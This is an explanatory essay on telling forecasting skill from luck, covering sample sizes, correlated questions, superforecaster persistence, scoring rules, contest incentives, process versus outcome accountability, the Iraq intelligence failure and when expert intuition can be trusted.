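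A simulation in the same paper shows how frustrating this can be. Three of the simulated agents based their forecasts on the true probabilities, with some error, and beat the market by between 0.003 and 0.005 over about 350 questions. None of these advantages was statistically significant, though it was easy to see that an agent guessing at random was worse than the market. (The agents carry the names of real AI models, but only as placeholders.)

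Real comparisons run into the same limits. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried five ways of organising a group of AI agents on 100 real market questions, and found no reliable difference between any two after allowing for the number of comparisons. FutureSearch compared models on about 1,500 questions, and the best two had Brier scores of 0.134 and 0.149. When it drew 10,000 random samples from its results, the same model came first in all of them.

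Rankings based on short records can also reverse. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes four AI models that scored above the median superforecaster on a preliminary leaderboard. By April 2026, after more questions had resolved, three had fallen below the median superforecaster. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in making this point, but the arithmetic supports it.

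### Questions that stand or fall together

All these calculations treat the questions as independent, but real questions are often related. Suppose an adviser answers ten questions about the same border crisis, such as whether the border will close, whether the ambassador will leave and whether grain prices will rise. If the crisis fades, the answer to most of them will be no. An adviser who expected it to fade will then get most of the ten right because of a single correct judgement.

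Statisticians have a simple approximation for this. If the questions come in groups of $m$, and the results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take the 660 questions that X needed to show an advantage over Y, and suppose that they came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3. They would be worth only about 180 independent questions, and X would probably fail to show the difference. Having ten times as many questions about each crisis is therefore far less useful than having ten times as many crises.

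Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's sample sizes are better read as minimums, because they assume independence, which they consider reasonable for markets on varied topics. Their contest picks the markets with the most trading in the previous day and those attracting attention, and on a busy news day several of these may be about the same story. FutureSearch's resampling has a similar weakness, since drawing repeatedly from one set of questions can't reveal luck that affects the whole set.

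Repeated forecasts on one question are an extreme case. A forecaster who estimates the chance that a border will close, and updates that estimate every day for three months, has made about ninety forecasts, but they all concern a single outcome.

### Winners found by searching

If 1,000 people with no special skill each guess ten coin flips, any one of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. On average about one person will, and the chance that at least one does is 62%. Someone who heard only about a perfect guesser, and not about the other 999 people, might dismiss luck as an explanation.

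A perfect record is still evidence of skill. Suppose one person in a thousand can predict 90% of coin flips. Such a person would get ten out of ten about 35% of the time. In a group of 1,000, we should then expect 0.35 skilled people with perfect records and 0.98 lucky ones, so somebody with a perfect record has about a 26% chance of being skilled. That is much higher than the 0.1% chance for a person picked at random, but luck is still the more likely explanation.

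People who become famous for predicting a financial crash or a surprising election are often like the perfect guesser, because thousands of people make such predictions and journalists look for the ones who were right. How much to discount their records depends on how many others made predictions, which is usually hard to find out.

A tournament has the advantage that everybody can see how many people entered, but the winner of a large one may not be its best forecaster. Suppose X competes against 1,000 rivals on 50 questions, each with a true probability of 70%. X always says 70%, while each rival tosses a coin on every question to choose between 50% and 90%. The rivals' scores are much worse, by an average of 0.04 per question, yet each rival has about a 6% chance of beating X. About 60 of them will finish ahead, so X comes roughly sixty-first despite making perfect forecasts. After 350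 questions, there is only about a 2% chance that any of the 1,000 rivals is ahead of X.

Comparing many forecasters with one another creates the same problem, because some pair is likely to differ by luck. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's five ways of organising AI agents make ten pairs, so the threshold for each pair would be 0.5%.

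The most reliable way to tell skill from luck is to ignore the results that brought a forecaster to our attention and look only at their later results. Someone who guessed ten coin flips correctly by luck will get about five of the next ten right.

### How far superforecasters kept their rank

The Good Judgment Project ran this test on a large scale. It ranked its forecasters after each season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, and named the top 2% superforecasters (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, by one of the project's participants, it takes around 100 questions to tell consistent forecasters from lucky ones.

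That is far fewer than 660, but the project was looking for much bigger differences than the one between X and Y. In the second year, the best individual scored about 0.07 and someone in the middle about 0.16. (These are half the figures in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), which are on the 0-to-2 scale.) The gap is nine times X's advantage over Y, although the year's top score presumably includes some good luck.

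*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of people picked for extreme results to get less extreme results the next time. A forecaster's score in one year reflects both skill and luck. The top forecasters are likely to have had a lot of both, but only their skill carries over to the next year. If the correlation between one year's scores and the next is $r$, a forecaster who was two standard deviations better than average should expect to be $2r$ standard deviations better than average the next year. She will probably be average if $r = 0$, because the scores were all luck, and will do just as well again if $r = 1$.

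Tetlock and colleagues report that experts gave contradictory answers when asked informally, before the results came in, what would happen to the superforecasters. One pessimist said, "Expect nothing. Your lucky 'supers' will soon regress toward the mean." Others thought the title would make them conceited. Optimists replied that past performance and intelligence were the best predictors of future performance, and that the superforecasters had both.

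In 2015 Barbara Mellers, who ran the project with Tetlock, and her colleagues reported in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions, "defying expectations of regression toward the mean" two years in a row. According to Kokotajlo, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas only about 2% would have if the rankings were pure luck. Across all the project's forecasters, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65.

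Talent alone doesn't easily explain both figures. If scores followed a bell curve with a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of one year's top 2% would make the next year's top 2%. Something else probably helped more of them stay there, most likely the project's decision to put the winners into elite teams of about twelve, where they could share information and criticise one another's forecasts. Teamwork also made ordinary forecasters in the project more accurate.

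This probably also explains why Tetlock and colleagues found no regression in the group, while Kokotajlo, looking at individuals, mentions some. The superforecasters' scores should have fallen in the second year as their good luck ran out, but better working conditions could have raised them again. The project could have separated the two effects by leaving a random half of its winners to work as before. Tetlock and colleagues were planning experiments on part of the question, such as telling ordinary forecasters that they were "late bloomers" and seeing whether they improved.

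Luck alone can't explain these results, however one divides the credit between talent and teams. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, conclude from this and other research that past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy. If teamwork accounts for part of a superforecaster's record, the minister should expect somewhat worse forecasts after hiring that person to work alone.

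### Hard questions and late forecasts

Forecasters in a tournament rarely answer all the same questions, so someone who chose hard ones can look worse than she is. The simplest correction compares each score with everybody else's on that question. Suppose Fay scores 0.04 on an easy question, where the average is 0.05 and the standard deviation among forecasters is 0.05. Gus scores 0.25 on a hard one, where the average is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Although Fay's Brier score is much better, she beat the average by only a fifth of a standard deviation, while Gus beat it by a full standard deviation. Averaging these *standardised* scores over many questions gives a fairer ranking.

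Standardised scores still depend on who else answered the question. A good forecaster may look mediocre on a question about shipping insurance if everyone else who answers it works in that industry.

*Item response models*, which psychologists developed for exams such as the American SAT, estimate each person's ability together with how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong people from weak ones. An easy sum can separate weak students from very weak ones, but it can't separate good students from excellent ones, because both groups will get it right. In forecasting, suppose that a given increase in skill improves people's scores by 0.10 on one question and by 0.01 on another. The model will give much more weight to the first question when it ranks them. Atanasov and Himmelstein add that such models can adjust for other influences, including time. These models have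 more to estimate than simpler ones, so they need many forecasters on each question before their estimates are informative.

Scores need to be adjusted for when each forecast was made, because questions get easier as the deadline approaches. Suppose Hana says in January that a border has an 80% chance of closing, when the average forecast is 50%. Ivan waits until March, when troops are moving and the average forecast is 94%, and says 95%. The border closes. Hana scores 0.04 and Ivan 0.0025 (lower is better), so a simple ranking favours Ivan, although his forecast added almost nothing to what other forecasters were already saying.

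Comparing each forecast with the average forecast of the same day corrects this. The average forecast scored 0.25 in January and 0.0036 in March, so Hana improved on it by 0.21 and Ivan by about 0.001. The Good Judgment Project's researchers also calculated a Brier score for each day of a question and averaged the daily scores. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* treats accuracy and timing as two parts of a forecast's quality and refines an item response model to suit forecasters who update their forecasts whenever they learn something relevant.

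### Finding skill sooner

Nine months is a long wait for a ranking, and some questions take years to resolve. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) argue in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* that changing how forecasts are scored can make it faster to identify good forecasters.

A yes-or-no outcome is a crude way to judge a probability. X scores worse than Y whenever an event doesn't happen, even though X's 70% was exactly right. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues develop scores that don't need the outcome. The standard version measures a forecast's squared distance from the crowd's combined forecast. Suppose the crowd's estimates are centred on the true 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Scored against them, X still has an average advantage of 0.01 over Y, but the standard deviation of that advantage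 falls from 0.092 to 0.02. About 30 questions would then distinguish X from Y as reliably as 660 questions scored on outcomes.

This depends heavily on the crowd. If its estimates were centred on 60%, the same method would rate Y as the better forecaster just as quickly. A forecaster who is right when most people are wrong will get credit only once the outcomes are known.

### How forecasters can spoil a record

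The crudest way to make a track record look better is to delete the misses. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% probability to each of twenty events that really have a 50% chance, and ten of them happen. His Brier score is 0.41, far worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50% every time. If he quietly deletes eight of his ten misses, he has ten successes out of twelve and a score of 0.14.

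A forecaster can choose easy questions without being dishonest. Someone who forecasts only whether governments will fall this week has easy questions, like the forecaster in the desert. Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes most of the benefit of choosing easy ones.

Stopping while ahead is harder to spot. Y is a worse forecaster than X but is ahead after the first question 30% of the time. Another 21% of the time, Y falls behind on the first question and moves ahead on the second. So if Y can choose when to stop and publish, Y has a 51% chance of a winning record within two questions. Forecasters should therefore commit in advance to a set of questions or a closing date.

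A person can also keep several records and show only one. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's contest prevents an agent from hiding its own misses, but anyone may register an agent, so a developer could enter a thousand and advertise the luckiest. The contest's record can therefore be reported selectively, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say it can't.

A prize can make track records misleading even when nobody hides any forecasts. Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe, but in a competition they want to come first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters competing for one prize on one event. One believes the event has an 80% chance, and the other reports 90%. If the first forecaster reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance.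 Reporting 95% instead would raise her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate, because she would then win whenever the event happens.

Some forecasters adjust their probabilities to improve their chance of winning a contest. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. He told the site afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five and winning a prize. His method was sensible, but his probabilities would have misled a team manager who took them at face value. The Good Judgment Project also gave its superforecaster title to the people with the best scores, so its forecasters may have had some reason to exaggerate. Their good calibration suggests that few did so by much.

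Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can fully remove the temptation if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is to add a lottery. Take each forecaster's score as 1 minus her Brier score, so that higher is better. With $n$ forecasters and one event, each one's chance of winning the prize is:

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{own score} - \text{average score of the others}\right)$$

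A forecaster who believes 80% now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80%, and 49.4% if she says 95%. Reporting her true belief still improves her chances slightly, but the result is mostly luck.

One design for contests with many independent events holds a separate lottery on each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but this can take a very long time. If X and Y competed honestly, X would have an 80% chance of being ahead after about 60 questions under ordinary scoring, compared with about 7,000 under the lottery system. An organiser who wants to identify the best forecaster quickly may reasonably prefer ordinary scoring and accept some exaggeration in the forecasts.

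The rules of popular forecasting sites have had similar faults. Sempere and Lawsen found in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper, and that Metaculus tournaments gave people a reason to distort their probabilities to improve their chances of a prize, and to withhold useful information.

Metaculus later changed its rules to add up each person's scores relative to other forecasters and pay winnings in proportion to the square of the total (Sylvain, *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*). This spreads the money more widely than a few large prizes would, but squaring still favours risk. A forecaster with a total of 10 gets 100 shares of the prize money, while one who gambles on an even chance of 20 or nothing gets 200 on average.

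## Judging the process before the outcome is known

The minister has to decide about the grain before winter, and can't wait for several hundred of her advisers' forecasts to resolve. In the meantime she can look for *process evidence*, meaning signs of reliability that she can observe before anyone knows the outcome. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected more than 40 measures that researchers have used to identify good forecasters, and sorted them into five families:

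- past accuracy, including calibration and discrimination
- agreement with peers, such as how close someone's forecasts are to the crowd's
- behaviour, such as how often people change their forecasts and how they explain them
- disposition, which covers intelligence, thinking style and personality
- expertise, which covers knowledge tests, qualifications and how expert people think they are

Only the first family needs outcomes.

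### How well the measures work

Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many of the measures on the same 515 people, who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves. An in-sample correlation compares a measure with accuracy on the same half, and an out-of-sample correlation compares it with accuracy on the other half, which is closer to the minister's problem. In the table, a positive number means that people who scored higher on the measure tended to be more accurate.

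| Family | Measure | In sample | Out of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Past Brier scores, standardised | – | 0.74 |
| Accuracy | Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | Calibration | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Agreement | Closeness to the crowd | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Behaviour | Small updates | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Behaviour | Frequent updates | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Behaviour | Number of questions answered | −0.25 | −0.25 |
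| Disposition | Intelligence tests | – | 0.27 |
| Disposition | Open-mindedness questionnaire | – | 0.10 |
| Disposition | Fox rather than hedgehog | – | 0.08 |
| Expertise | Political knowledge test | – | 0.10 |
| Expertise | Advanced degree | – | −0.01 |
| Expertise | Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Suppose the minister picks two of these forecasters at random and has to guess which is more accurate. If the scores follow bell curves, she will be right about 59% of the time by choosing the one with the better intelligence test result, about 70% by choosing the one whose forecasts are closer to the crowd's, and about 77% by choosing the one with the better past scores. Choosing the one who claims more expertise will do about as well as chance.

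Even past accuracy is a weaker guide over longer periods. The 0.74 comes from random halves of the same questions. Leaderboard rankings in one season correlated at only 0.37 and 0.44 with rankings in the next, below the 0.65 that Kokotajlo gives for the project.

### Staying close to the crowd

Witkowski and colleagues' proxy scores measure how close a person's forecasts are to the crowd's. This closeness predicts accuracy because a crowd's average forecast is usually better than most of its members' forecasts, and it does so even with a person's first forecast on each question.

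The obvious way to cheat is to copy the crowd's forecast. Even an honest forecaster who always agrees with the crowd adds little to it. If three people say 60%, a fourth says 90% and the event happens, their average of 67.5% scores 0.11. Without the fourth person, the average would have been 60% and scored 0.16, so she improved the crowd's score by about 0.05. Researchers call this her *contribution score*. It is higher for people who know something the others don't, but it can't be calculated until the question resolves. Closeness to the crowd works slightly better for spotting poor forecasters than for spotting outstanding ones.

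Atanasov and Himmelstein also built a statistical model to predict accuracy without using any outcomes. Its most important predictor was closeness to the crowd, followed by how extreme a person's first forecasts were. These can both indicate accuracy because averages tend to be too cautious, as with the five advisers who each put 70% on bin Laden being in the compound. A good forecaster may therefore be close to the crowd but somewhat more extreme.

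### Why small steps help

People who change their forecasts often and in small steps tend to be more accurate. One explanation starts from the fact that a coherent forecaster can't expect her forecast to rise at the next change. If she did, she should already have raised it.

Let $p_0$ be her first forecast and $o$ the outcome (1 or 0), and count the outcome as her last change, to 100% or 0%. Because each change is zero on average whatever came before it, the squares of the changes simply add up. By her own probabilities:

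$$\text{expected total of squared changes} = \text{expected value of } (o-p_0)^2 = p_0(1-p_0)$$

Someone who starts at 50% should therefore have squared changes in her forecast that total 0.25 on average. Suppose she goes from 50% to 80%, down to 40% and up to 70%, and then the event happens. Her total is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.43. One such case doesn't show a mistake, since news sometimes points one way and then the other. But if she averages 0.43 over many questions she started at 50%, she is overreacting to the news.

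The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test along these lines and found that most of the project's forecasters moved their forecasts too much. Forecasters with more excess movement were less accurate, with an out-of-sample correlation of 0.30 between excess movement and error. Oddly, the relationship didn't reverse for people who moved too little. How far people were from the ideal amount of movement, in either direction, predicted accuracy less well than how much they moved.

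The benefits of frequent updates and small updates seem to have different causes. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, the first forecasts of people who updated often were hardly better than anyone else's (a correlation of 0.09), but their last forecasts were much better (0.44). They were probably keeping up with the news. The project scored forecasts daily, so anyone who forgot about a question got a worse score. People who updated in small steps already had better first forecasts (0.44), and someone who starts near the right answer has less to correct. An adviser who started with a bad forecast wouldn't improve it by changing it slowly.

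### Coherence and written reasons

Probabilities that contradict one another are a bad sign, and the Brier score shows why. Suppose an adviser puts 80% on the border closing and, asked separately, 60% on its staying open. The nearest pair that adds up to 100% is 60% and 40%. Adding the squared errors of the two forecasts gives:

| | The border closes | The border stays open |
|---|---|---|
| His forecasts, 80% and 60% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
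| Corrected to 60% and 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The correction improves his score by 0.08 whatever happens, so the minister can tell that his forecasts need correcting without knowing anything about the border. In a small study with 11 forecasting questions, scores on an 18-item coherence test correlated 0.50 with accuracy. The Good Judgment Project couldn't check this on its own questions because its website forced the probabilities to add up to 1. Coherence alone isn't enough, as Kadane showed with the example of a man whose beliefs are coherent but who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day.

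Forecasters' written explanations also contain clues to their accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that, in two sets of explanations analysed by Karvetski and colleagues, more accurate forecasters more often mentioned a comparison class, meaning a group of similar past cases (correlations of 0.18 and 0.32), and more often weighed opposing considerations (0.20 and 0.28). They also wrote more about the past and less about the future. Looking up how often similar disputes closed the border gives a forecaster a base rate to start from, while Tetlock's Quebec exercise showed that detailed stories about how a crisis might develop easily inflate probabilities.

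Some of these clues mean different things in different settings. Words that express uncertainty accompanied better forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, but worse ones in statements about company earnings. Another clue comes from a test that includes questions with no correct answer and is scored by whether people skip them. Performance on this test correlated with accuracy at 0.46, perhaps because people who notice that they can't answer a question are also careful with the ones they can.

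### What happened to the foxes

Tetlock's distinction between foxes and hedgehogs predicted accuracy poorly when the Good Judgment Project tested it again. People who described themselves as foxes were slightly more accurate, but the correlation of 0.08 was small enough to be due to chance. The project didn't use the fox-hedgehog scale to choose its superforecasters, although David Epstein wrote in *Range* that it had looked for the "foxiest forecasters".

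This is weaker evidence against Tetlock's idea than it looks. Answers to the scale's ten items barely correlated with one another (reliability was 0.31, where 1 is perfect), so the scale can't have measured any single trait well. The forecasters were mostly keen amateurs, whereas Tetlock had studied professional experts. And people who have heard that foxes forecast better may call themselves foxes, so any questionnaire of this kind would become less useful as the finding became famous.

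The behaviour that Tetlock associated with foxes predicted accuracy better than the label "fox" did. He expected foxes to say "however" and to change their minds, and in the later data, weighing opposing considerations and updating often both predicted accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise anyone who wants open-minded forecasters to look more at how often they update than at what they say about their own open-mindedness.

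### When results overtake tests

Atanasov and Himmelstein belonged to one of the teams in IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Before its first season, in 2018, volunteers spent about 50 minutes on tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge. Of these volunteers, 326 made at least five forecasts on the season's 188 questions. The test results, together with age, gender and education, explained about 14% of the differences in accuracy among those 326.

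The team then ordered the questions by when they resolved and used people's performance on the first 10, the first 20 and so on up to 80 to predict their accuracy on the remaining 108. Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted accuracy better than the tests did. With 80 resolved, a model that combined all the predictors explained 57% of the differences in accuracy if it used item response scores, and 34% if it used simpler ones.

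"Past performance" overtook the tests after only 20 questions had resolved, but much of it at that stage was evidence of effort, because it included how many forecasts people had made. Until about 40 questions had resolved, this count predicted later accuracy better than people's scores did. The average volunteer answered only 14 questions all season, so most would have had just one or two results after the first 20 had resolved.

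The second season used 547 paid workers, who had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session. They differed less in effort than the volunteers had, and their scores were the best predictor as soon as they were available. A shorter set of tests, again combined with age, gender and education, still explained about 11% of the differences in scores. Education had been one of the best early predictors among the volunteers, but it did not predict the workers' scores, probably because only 11% of them had a degree.

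For an organisation that is hiring forecasters, this suggests using tests to decide whom to try out and then relying on results.

### Answering for the process or the result

An organisation can also use what it knows about process to decide what to reward. It can use *process accountability*, where people have to justify how they reached a judgement, or *outcome accountability*, where they answer only for how it turned out. Earlier laboratory research mostly favoured process accountability, partly because pressure for results seemed to make people think less carefully and stick to failing plans. But most of these experiments lasted a single session and used tasks in which following good practice reliably led to good results.

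The Good Judgment Project compared accuracy scores with process scores in its fourth season, from August 2014 to June 2015, with 1,850 people and more than 130 questions. Everyone in the main experiment took the same 90-minute course, which taught them to look for comparison classes, adjust forecasts as news arrived and review their mistakes. The project then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The outcome group received accuracy scores as questions resolved, the process group received a monthly process score, and the hybrid group received both, weighted equally.

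Half of the process score came from behaviours that had been associated with accuracy in the previous three seasons, such as updating often, reading news articles and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful each explanation was and how well it applied the course material.

The table shows the Brier score of each group's average forecast, halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale. It also shows how often a rater changed their own forecast after reading an explanation from the group.

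| Group | Brier score | Raters who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.14 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.15 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.165 | 10.6% |

The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the season. The differences between individuals were smaller, and individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group.

Raters acted on the process group's explanations more often than on the outcome group's, so the process group was better at passing on what it knew, or at least at persuading people. When raters changed their forecasts, they moved in the right direction 85% of the time. But when raters acted on an explanation, one from the process group improved their forecasts no more than one from the outcome group did.

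Prompt feedback, rather than having to answer for results, may explain much of the outcome group's advantage over the process group. The process group found out what had happened on each question but didn't get accuracy scores until the season ended. The hybrid group saw its accuracy scores throughout and did nearly as well as the outcome group. A fairer test would give every group its accuracy scores on the same schedule and change only what people had to answer for.

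The project also had a group that was not held accountable for anything, and its average forecast scored 0.205. Its members joined separately and received no training, so the comparison with this group is weaker evidence about accountability than the other three comparisons.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Outcome accountability worked with more than 130 questions, so good and bad luck could even out. But a minister, a general or a surgeon may have to answer for a single decision. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, cite the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's finding that people often judge such decisions by how well they turned out rather than how carefully they were made, a tendency called *outcome bias*.

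In their 1988 experiments, Baron and Hershey described decisions to people, such as whether to carry out a risky operation, and included what the decision-maker knew at the time. They gave the same decision a good outcome in one version and a bad outcome in another. People rated the decision as better when it turned out well, even though the decision-maker knew the same things in both versions.

The full description matters because outcomes are often fair evidence about a process we can't see. A correct prediction rightly raised the minister's confidence that her adviser had done research from 50% to 62%. Baron and Hershey's readers didn't have this reason to judge by the outcome, because they already knew what information the surgeon had. If the minister has read an adviser's working and found it sound, a bad result should change her opinion of him much less than if she had seen only his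 answer.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate declared that Iraq was accumulating weapons of mass destruction. George Tenet, the CIA director, assured the Bush administration that the case was a "slam dunk". The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no such stockpiles. The analysts were confident and wrong, but that alone does not show that they reasoned badly, or that better reasoning would have given the right answer.

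In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), the political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed the official American and British inquiries into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, a case he returned to in his book *Why Intelligence Fails*. He found that analysts had failed to spell out their assumptions, consider rival explanations or look for evidence that might prove them wrong. But he thought that correcting these faults would mainly have made them less certain rather than changed their conclusion, because Iraq had used chemical weapons before and Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors was hard to explain if he had nothing to hide.

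Here is how this could happen, using invented numbers. Suppose Iraq's history alone justified an 80% chance that it had the weapons, or odds of 4 to 1. Five reports then arrive, each twice as likely if the weapons exist as if they don't. An analyst who treats the reports as independent doubles the odds five times, to 128 to 1, and is more than 99% sure. A more careful analyst discovers that all five come from one informant, so he doubles the odds only once, to 8 to 1. He also notices that searches have found nothing, which he considers half as likely if the weapons exist as if they don't, so he halves the odds to 4 to 1. He is much less certain than his colleague, but he still thinks there is an 80% chance that Iraq has the weapons.

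The answer depends heavily on the starting probability. If Iraq's history had justified starting at only 40%, the careless analyst would have ended above 95% while the careful one stayed at 40%, so a better process would have reversed the conclusion. Jervis's view is therefore partly a judgement about how suspicious Iraq's behaviour looked before the secret reports came in.

It also matters when the process stops. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time of the invasion. If the careful analyst had given three more rounds of empty searches the same weight as the first, his estimate would have fallen from 80% to 33%. That drop is probably too large, since well-hidden weapons could escape several searches for the same reason. Still, a process that looked reasonable in October could have become a poor one by March if nobody revised the estimate.

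Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of Jervis's book, describes a "logic-trap" in his other main case, the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution. Analysts assumed that the shah would crack down if the unrest became serious, so they took his restraint as a sign that it wasn't serious. Only the revolution could prove them wrong. Anyone could have spotted this fault in advance by asking what evidence would change the analysts' minds. But Jervis also says that revolutions are very hard to predict, so analysts who avoided the trap might have missed this one too.

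If intelligence agencies had been less certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, the United States might still have invaded. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Jervis thinks presidents usually want confident answers from intelligence agencies, partly because they have to sell their policies to the public. Tetlock and Mellers mention an account in which Vice President Cheney treated even a 1% chance of missing such weapons as intolerable. To someone with that view, an estimate of 80% is as good a reason to act as one of 99%. The lower estimate would have mattered more to members of Congress who would support war only if the weapons almost certainly existed.

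### Blame and ritual

The Iraq estimate followed another intelligence failure, over the attacks of 11 September 2001. Critics said that the agencies had failed to link the evidence they had before the attacks, and later that they had inferred too much from the evidence on Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency blamed for missing a threat starts giving warnings on weaker evidence and raises more false alarms. When critics blame it for those, it demands stronger evidence again and misses more threats.

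Suppose an agency has to tell unstable governments from stable ones, and the evidence overlaps so much that it can't avoid mistakes. Each of the first three rows below shows the same ability with a different threshold for giving a warning. (The evidence for the two kinds of government follows bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart, or two in the last row.)

| | Unstable governments it warns about | Stable governments it warns about |
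|---|---|---|
| Before any criticism | 69% | 31% |
| After blame for a miss | 84% | 50% |
| After blame for a false alarm | 50% | 16% |
| With better analysis | 84% | 16% |

Neither kind of blame makes the agency better at telling the two apart. Tetlock and Mellers expect an agency in this position to protect itself with vague estimates and with offices that do little more than display its commitment to good practice.

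A serious objection to judging people by their process is that once analysts know what a good process looks like, they can go through the steps without thinking any better. An adviser who knows that the minister likes comparison classes can put one in every memo after he has already made up his mind.

The accountability experiment gives this objection some support. People whose explanations were rated higher were generally more accurate, with a correlation of 0.27. Yet the process group got higher ratings than the outcome group and made worse forecasts. Its higher ratings came largely from writing longer explanations and reporting more use of the course's methods. A sign of good forecasting can become misleading when people are rewarded for showing it.

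But the process group made a real effort to use the methods. In all three groups, people who reported using more of the methods were more accurate, and the relationship was about as strong in the process group as in the others. If its members had been reporting methods at random, the relationship should have been weaker in that group.

The best way to keep a process from becoming a ritual is to keep checking it against results. Tetlock and Mellers pointed out in 2011 that American intelligence agencies rated how well analysts followed official standards, but hadn't tested whether analysts with higher ratings made more accurate judgements. Supervisors might have been giving better ratings to people who agreed with them. The agencies also required trainees to learn a set of techniques for avoiding bias, with no evidence that the techniques worked. An agency that scores forecasts could teach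 a technique to a random half of its trainees and see whether their forecasts became more accurate than those of the other half.

Some signs of a good process are also harder to fake than others. The Good Judgment Project told its process group in general terms how it calculated their scores, but kept the exact list of behaviours secret. A minister could ask an adviser for the dated forecasts he made before she hired him, with every revision, since he can't later add the small updates he should have made at the time.

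## Whether a record carries over to other kinds of question

The past forecasts that the minister asks for may be about a different kind of question from hers. Suppose an adviser has made 300 dated forecasts about elections, oil prices and ceasefires, all of which resolved within a year, and his scores are excellent. The minister is planning a railway and wants to know whether the border will still be open in 25 years. She would like to trust his answer because his earlier forecasts were accurate.

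Three things have to be true for this to work:

- He goes about B in the same way as he went about A.
- That way of working suits B.
- B is predictable, at least to some extent.

A forecaster with a good record may have succeeded by reading the news every morning and adjusting his forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, people with that habit made first forecasts that were hardly better than other people's, so the habit won't help with a single forecast about whether a border will be closed in 25 years. If he also looked up how often similar borders had closed, that habit might carry over. If nobody can predict the border that far ahead, even the best forecaster can only give a minister a base rate.

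### Where experience teaches people to predict

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein studied experts he admired, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn them.

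Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a set of signs, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. Infected babies did show these signs, and the nurses had seen many sick babies and soon found out which ones were infected.

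Stock picking doesn't meet the first condition. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Traders find out quickly whether they were right, but there is no pattern for them to learn from that feedback.

Prompt feedback can even mislead people. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients on his ward would get typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, and his record was excellent because he was spreading the disease.

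Most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at checking accounts but worse at noticing fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Even the nurses' skill is narrow, because some signs of infection in newborns are the opposite of those in adults. A nurse with a superb record on babies could do worse than a beginner if she relied on the same signs in an adult ward. She might not notice, because people can't reliably tell a skilled hunch from an unskilled one by how confident they feel.

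These conditions apply to intuition, and a forecaster who works from statistics may need less practice. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' judgements with predictions from simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and worse in 8. They could use cues too weak for people to learn from experience, and applied them consistently. So something may be predictable even if professionals fail to predict it.

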